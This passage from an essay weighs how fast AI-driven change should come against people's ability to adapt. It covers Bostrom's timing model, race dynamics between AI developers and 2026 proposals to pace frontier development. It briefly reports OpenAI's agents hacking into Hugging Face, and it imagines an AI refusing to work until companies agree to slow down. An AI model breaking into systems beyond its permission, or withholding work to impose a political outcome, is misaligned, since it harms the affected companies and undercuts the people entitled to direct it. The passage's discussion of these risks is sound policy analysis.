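The case for moving faster than people can adapt therefore rests largely on the hope of a very long life. That hope may be reasonable, but nobody has shown that medicine can stop ageing, and in Bostrom's model the benefit starts on launch day. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. Superintelligence would have to overcome the same delays. He also allows that people may value a tenth century of life less than another decade now, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

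Critics object to the risks Bostrom is willing to consider. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls this position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

He does warn that attempts to pause could go wrong, and two of his warnings concern adaptation. A pause that politicians presented as a short break for society to adjust might become a permanent ban. Or AI development might stop while computer hardware kept improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended, before people could get used to weaker systems. The toy model shows why a steady pace is much better for helping people adapt than a long pause followed by a rush. Spreading a change of size 1 over ten years has a total cost of 10. Waiting nine years and making the whole change in the tenth has a total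 cost of 59.5, because people suffer nearly all the delay and still have to adjust in a single year.

### Fast medicine, slower social change

The reader of *Against Explosive Growth* who saw disruption as no reason to "preserve death" wanted medicine to advance quickly and other things to change more slowly. The toy model supports treating changes separately. Maria's brother needs his cure urgently, and the town would hardly have to adjust to it. If b is 25 and k is 2 for a cure of size 1, the best time is under five months. For office work, with b at 1 and k at 50, it is still ten years. These values are invented, but with any reasonable values, the best time for a cure would be much shorter than for automating bookkeeping.

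Early medical progress would also make it less harmful to wait for everything else. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of death than they would face by waiting ten years today. In one of his scenarios, superintelligent AI is already available and has an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best pause as 6.3 years at present death rates, and 18 years if medicine has already reduced death rates to those of healthy young adults.

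Governments already treat technologies differently according to their use, requiring a regulator's approval for a new drug but not for bookkeeping software. Beraja and Zorzi mention that Nevada taxes transport companies that use self-driving vehicles, and that the Swiss canton of Geneva has considered a tax on shops that install automated cashiers. A government could likewise give medical researchers the best available AI while taxing its use in occupations where many people would otherwise lose their jobs at once.

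The division would be harder to maintain for AI than for drugs or checkouts. An AI able to design a drug, plan a trial and analyse the results could probably do a company's accounts as well. Beraja and Zorzi note that it can be difficult to tell which AI algorithms replace workers. If a hospital bought an AI to read scans and then used it for billing, a tax inspector would have to know what the AI did each day, not just who bought it. Narrower medical systems would be easier to control, but they might discover less.

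AI companies can earn a great deal by selling systems that do office work, and they spend part of that money on better models. If heavy taxes cut those sales, medical progress might slow too. A government could spend the tax revenue on medical research, but it would have to choose the projects well.

Even with excellent AI, rapid medical progress would require some rapid social change, because factories, clinics and regulators would all have to keep up. Patients and medical workers might welcome the change, but some people would still lose their jobs or have to work very differently. Radiology could be among the first occupations to disappear.

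The biggest difficulty is that some cures would transform society by themselves. Ending ageing, for example, would affect almost everything. A pension scheme designed to support people for 20 years after they retire could not support them for 200. Senior staff might keep their posts for a century, children might never inherit a house, and marriage vows would mean something different. People would surely want the treatment before they had worked out how to handle these changes, and an AI that made them wait until then would be serving them badly. But the treatment would force the rest of life to change quickly too.

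The case for selective speed is therefore strongest for treatments that save lives without greatly changing how people live. Many such treatments exist, and speeding them up would not require explosive growth across the whole economy. For a cure for ageing, the realistic choice is to accept rapid social change in some areas and use the longer lives it brings to make changes more slowly in others.

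### Who gains and who loses at each pace

People who are seriously ill or very old have the most to gain from speed. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year has only about a 35 percent chance of surviving a ten-year delay, compared with 99 percent for someone whose yearly chance is 0.1 percent. Bostrom rejects the view that years after about 70 add little, partly because old people themselves disagree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Accepting the view would give more weight to the young and favour a longer wait.

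Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours speed, since people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. But his argument leaves out the costs of adjustment. A poor worker with no savings is likely to suffer most if her job disappears, because she cannot borrow or wait for a better one. If she also has a bad heart, she might need new treatments to arrive quickly even though rapid automation would hurt her.

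Workers in occupations that AI can take over gain most from a slower pace, though how much they gain depends on their age. A 63-year-old bookkeeper may be able to retire a little early, while a 45-year-old needs another 20 years of work. Other workers often gain from rapid automation, because their wages rise and the things they buy become cheaper. Judging by Beraja and Zorzi's figures, slowing automation would reduce these gains. People who most need cheap services, such as families who cannot afford a lawyer or a tutor, could lose more.

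Governments can partly compensate workers displaced by fast automation, but nobody can compensate a person who died waiting for it. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, the same as giving $20,000 to each of 650 workers. By that measure, slowing automation to spare those workers a loss of $20,000 each would do more harm than good if the delay actually caused more than one death. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a government that could send money directly to the people who lost out would likewise have no reason to tax the technology. In practice, governments find it hard to identify these people, and money cannot replace everything they lose. Still, where lives depend on a particular use of AI, moving quickly and supporting the people it displaces will usually serve people better than making patients wait.

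A slower AI takeoff would both help and harm young people. Most can wait for new medicine at little risk, and they have more years to lose if superintelligence goes badly. They can also choose their first occupation after seeing what AI has done to the old ones, which is why Beraja and Zorzi's new generations do slightly better without the tax. In a fast takeoff, however, an 18-year-old might choose nursing or law with no idea whether the job will exist when she graduates. A slower pace would make her choice safer, but she would spend more of her working life in a changing economy, and her parents might die of something a faster pace would have cured.

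Bostrom's calculation includes only people already alive. Future people will not have to give up occupations and customs they never knew, so they have little interest in a gentle transition for its own sake. Whether the change happened in 2040 or 2060 will matter little to someone born in 2300, but it will matter a great deal to her if people made bad decisions in a hurry and could not reverse them. If twenty more years of gradual change would lead to better laws and a fairer distribution of power, she could gain far more than she lost through the delay. Barnett doubts that more time would help much, because he thinks civilization has never had much control over how its values develop. If he is right, a slower pace would do little for future people, and the choice should depend mainly on the people alive to go through it.

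## Why change can go faster than people want

Even if people agreed on what pace of change was best for them, nobody might be able to set it. The pace depends on what many companies, governments and customers do, and each may have good reason to hurry while wishing that everyone would slow down. Change can therefore go faster than people want even if every AI does what its users ask.

### A race between two developers

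Suppose two AI companies, A and B, divide a market worth 10 points a year. If they develop AI at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one speeds up, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Speeding up also causes accidents and public anger, so each company that does it lowers each company's result by 2 points. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
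| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A speeds up | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company scores one point more by speeding up, whatever the other does. Both therefore speed up and get 1 point each, although both would rather have had 5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies in July. The table leaves out everyone else, so neither company's score would change if the race also destroyed a million jobs.

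The outcome depends on how much of the damage falls on the companies themselves. Speeding up brings a company 3 points of extra sales and does it 2 points of damage. If that damage were more than 3 points, the company would do better to hold back, whatever the other company did. A fine of more than 1 point for speeding up would have the same effect.

The companies might also hold back if they faced the same choice every year. A would gain 1 point by breaking an agreement, then lose 4 points a year once B stopped holding back too. A would be worse off overall unless it valued each year's income at less than a fifth of the previous year's. But this only works if B can see what A is doing and can respond in later years. If AI that improves itself could give the leader a permanent advantage, the threat of a response would deter A much less.

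### Keeping up with other people

People who use AI can also push one another to adopt it faster. Suppose Maria is one of many bookkeepers who compete for the same clients and earn $40,000 each. Each can learn to work with AI over several years at almost no cost, or this year at a cost of $3,000 in courses and lost evenings. Bookkeepers who learn this year will win clients from those who take longer.

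| Other bookkeepers who hurry | Maria's income if she hurries | Maria's income if she takes her time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $47,000 | $40,000 |
| Half | $42,000 | $35,000 |
| All | $37,000 | $30,000 |

Maria earns $7,000 more by hurrying, whatever the other bookkeepers do. They face the same choice, so they all hurry and earn $37,000 each, when they could have kept earning $40,000 if everyone had taken their time. An AI company that looked only at its sales would conclude that every bookkeeper in the country wanted to adopt AI at once. A bookkeeper who refuses also earns less as others adopt, so someone who could afford to ignore AI in January might not be able to by December.

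The clients may gain from the rush, and if getting better bookkeeping sooner is worth more to them than the $3,000 each bookkeeper spends, it could be good for people in general. The waste is clearer when people compete for something fixed. Parents might buy AI tutors mainly because other applicants to a university have them. The children may learn more, but the university will not have any more places.

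### Whose failure is it?

The failure seems to lie with the institutions that direct the AI, such as companies, markets and governments, rather than with the AI itself. If company A replaced its AI with another that was just as obedient, the race would go on as before, but it might stop if legislators fined companies for speeding up. Fishing fleets have depleted fish stocks for similar institutional reasons.

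AI differs from a fishing boat in two ways. If it handled its own adoption, workers could no longer slow its spread by objecting or striking, and competition would set more of the pace. Developers could also build AI that does more than obey. A "socially aligned" system, in Korinek and Balwit's terms, would consider everyone it affected, so it might tell an executive how the race was harming other people, or help rival companies negotiate a slower pace. But if it refused to work until they agreed, it would be deciding a political question itself, and many people would find that more alarming than the race.

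Calling the result "misalignment" reminds people that obedient AI can still serve them badly. But most people take misaligned AI to mean AI with the wrong goals, so legislators who hear the word may wait for engineers to fix a problem that needs a tax or a treaty. It is clearer to say that the outcome is misaligned with human interests and that, in this case, institutions need to change.

### What AI leaders asked for in 2026

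During 2026, many people who build AI said they were caught in a race of this kind. In July, employees of the leading companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have the option, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

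The signers included "society at large" among those who might need more time, but they wanted that time for addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Some of their personal comments came closer to the argument that people could not adapt to a fast takeoff. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, wrote that AI might progress much faster than societies and states can adapt. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, warned that society might not be ready for the current rate of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and said the world needed tools for pacing AI "so society can prepare".

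Altman said on a podcast around the same time that AI might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around its new abilities, according to Axios. OpenAI's agents had just hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and engineers use "harden" to mean making a computer system more difficult to break into. Altman may have meant more than that, but a country could get much better at keeping hackers out without helping its bookkeepers adapt to AI.

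Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote in July that AI's impact could be "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". If the Industrial Revolution took about eighty years, that would mean ten times as much change in eight years. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that he wanted all of society to discuss new economic models and human purpose. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, the standards body he proposed would test new models for cybersecurity, biological and similar dangers up to 30 days before release, and the leading labs could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. These tests would be narrower than the discussion he wanted, and a model could pass all of them and still put a million people out of work.

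The best-known call to slow down is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026. He wanted companies to improve AI more slowly so that efforts to prevent risks could keep up. His two main worries were AI's growing ability to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment. He also listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks. He added that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate, but his main reason for slowing down was safety.

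Amodei had written more directly about adaptation earlier in the year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that people who lose their jobs to AI will need meaning and purpose as well as an income, and that society will have to work out together how they can find that meaning. He suggested that governments could allow more time for this by slowing job losses, for example by giving employers tax incentives to avoid layoffs or partly compensating people who have to take lower-paid work. But he wanted new drugs to be approved faster. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he urged regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. So Amodei wants some changes to come slowly for people's sake, but the measures he suggested for this would slow job losses, not AI research.

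Altman and Hassabis both replied favourably to the September essay. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised to give independent evaluators the same access Amodei had offered, as Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports. Hassabis said the details needed work but "the direction is correct", according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. Neither short reply mentioned people's need to adapt.

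Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company already has good reason to take the time it needs, because users don't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking its rivals to do the same. In the game between A and B, Zuckerberg thinks a company already loses more than it gains by hurrying.

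He may be right about some failures of safety. But a bookkeeper who loses her clients to a perfectly reliable AI is not the AI company's customer, and she has nobody to sue. The company bears little of her loss, so it has little self-interested reason to slow down for her. Zuckerberg had also written in August that delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage US leadership, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. That belief is hard to reconcile with his expectation that companies will take as long as they need.

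Most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, and the heads of several leading companies agreed, but the race continued. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the technology writer Alberto, reports that President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The American and Chinese governments did take steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help after an accident but would not slow AI development.

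### Proposals for setting a pace

The companies could agree to go more slowly, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* notes that it is unclear whether the authorities would allow such an agreement. Each company would also need to know whether the others were keeping their word. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside every company, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but complains that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

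Companies that stay outside an agreement can weaken it even if it is well monitored, because they can gain customers while the others hold back. Forlini (2026) makes this point about Meta, whose models had caught up with the best by October, in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and November 18, according to the website Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic then announced that it was delaying its next model.

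Amodei therefore wants a law that binds every leading company. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he doesn't want to rely on self-regulation because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for the law, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

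The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The table gives its median estimates, which assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the takeoff.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
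|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because its other research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these numbers come from a model and are very uncertain.

A takeoff slow enough for safety could still be much too fast for people to adapt. Five months might be extremely valuable to researchers trying to make a dangerous system safe, but it would do little for people who have to change occupations. At the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimated for American workers in routine jobs, about 1 percent would move to other work in five months, and about 5 percent in two years.

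A legal speed limit would also give someone the power to stop a company's research. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker reports that he also fears the biggest companies would write the rules to keep out competitors. Hanson similarly fears the power that controlling the future would require. Amodei does say that officials should follow a well-defined process so that they cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, but only to the extent that courts and legislators enforce it well. Congress may not pass such a law soon anyway. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that the new Democratic majority could improve the law's chances but points out that Trump could veto it.

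If the United States slowed down alone, China could catch up. Amodei believes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, so he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the two countries discuss safety. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume but go as slowly as they could without losing.

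Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz replies that the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead is a reason to oppose only a pause that excludes them, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome one that included everyone. Amodei also argues that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, so he might oppose even a universal pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

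Competition between countries makes it harder to slow AI research than to slow the use of AI. If the United States taxed the automation of bookkeeping, American companies could keep developing the best AI in the world, and the tax wouldn't require China's agreement. Exporters might lose sales to foreign rivals that automated faster, but businesses that serve local customers, such as dentists, would not. Amodei's tax incentives for avoiding layoffs would work similarly. For people who care mainly about adaptation, such measures are more practical than a global agreement to slow research, and they target the harm more directly.

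### A pause for the problems that alignment leaves

Some people want to pause AI development for reasons that would remain even if AI were perfectly obedient. The essay *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* lists eight areas of concern, including permanent mass unemployment, gradual disempowerment, AI-assisted coups and the welfare of AI systems themselves. Its author argues that any one of these could ruin the future, so solving the other seven would not be enough. A pause would give people more time to work on all of them.

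A pause that helps a little with every problem can improve the overall odds more than a complete solution to one. Suppose that people face eight problems and have a 90 percent chance of solving each in time, independently of the others. Their chance of solving all eight is then only 43 percent. Making certain of solving one would raise that to 48 percent, but a pause that raised each chance to 95 percent would raise it to 66 percent. The advantage of a pause would be smaller if the problems were closely connected, because a fair way of sharing power, for instance, might help with several of them.

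One alternative is to build superintelligent AI first and ask it to solve the rest. The author thinks this would fail either way. If the AI's values were fixed from the start, people would have to settle the moral questions before building it. If whoever controlled it could change its goals, the first people to control it could use it to take over the world. The author admits that a global pause may be too difficult, but expects it to be easier than solving every problem in a hurry.

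One reader would rather pause later, when AI can greatly speed up work on these problems, because each month of pause would then achieve more. But in a fast takeoff, the right moment to pause might last only a few weeks, so governments would have to be ready before it came. The same reader would also take more care to prevent a pause from concentrating power.

Another reader argued that an AI that truly did what someone wanted would also solve unemployment and the other problems to that person's satisfaction, so the real question was whose wishes it would serve. The reader compared this to a presidential election with enormous stakes rather than a theoretical puzzle. The author replied that power-hungry people would almost certainly win, and the reader agreed that the problem might be hard enough to justify a pause. But if the problem is a struggle for power, a pause also gives more time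 to those who are already ahead. It would help ordinary people only if they used the time to organize while they still had some influence.

A pause would also do little to help people adapt if a rush followed it, as in the toy model. But while the development of new AI was paused, firms would keep adopting the AI that already existed, and people could get used to it before anything more capable arrived. This would help most if the pause came when AI could do some office work but not nearly all of it, because people would have real changes to learn from and still have other jobs to move into.
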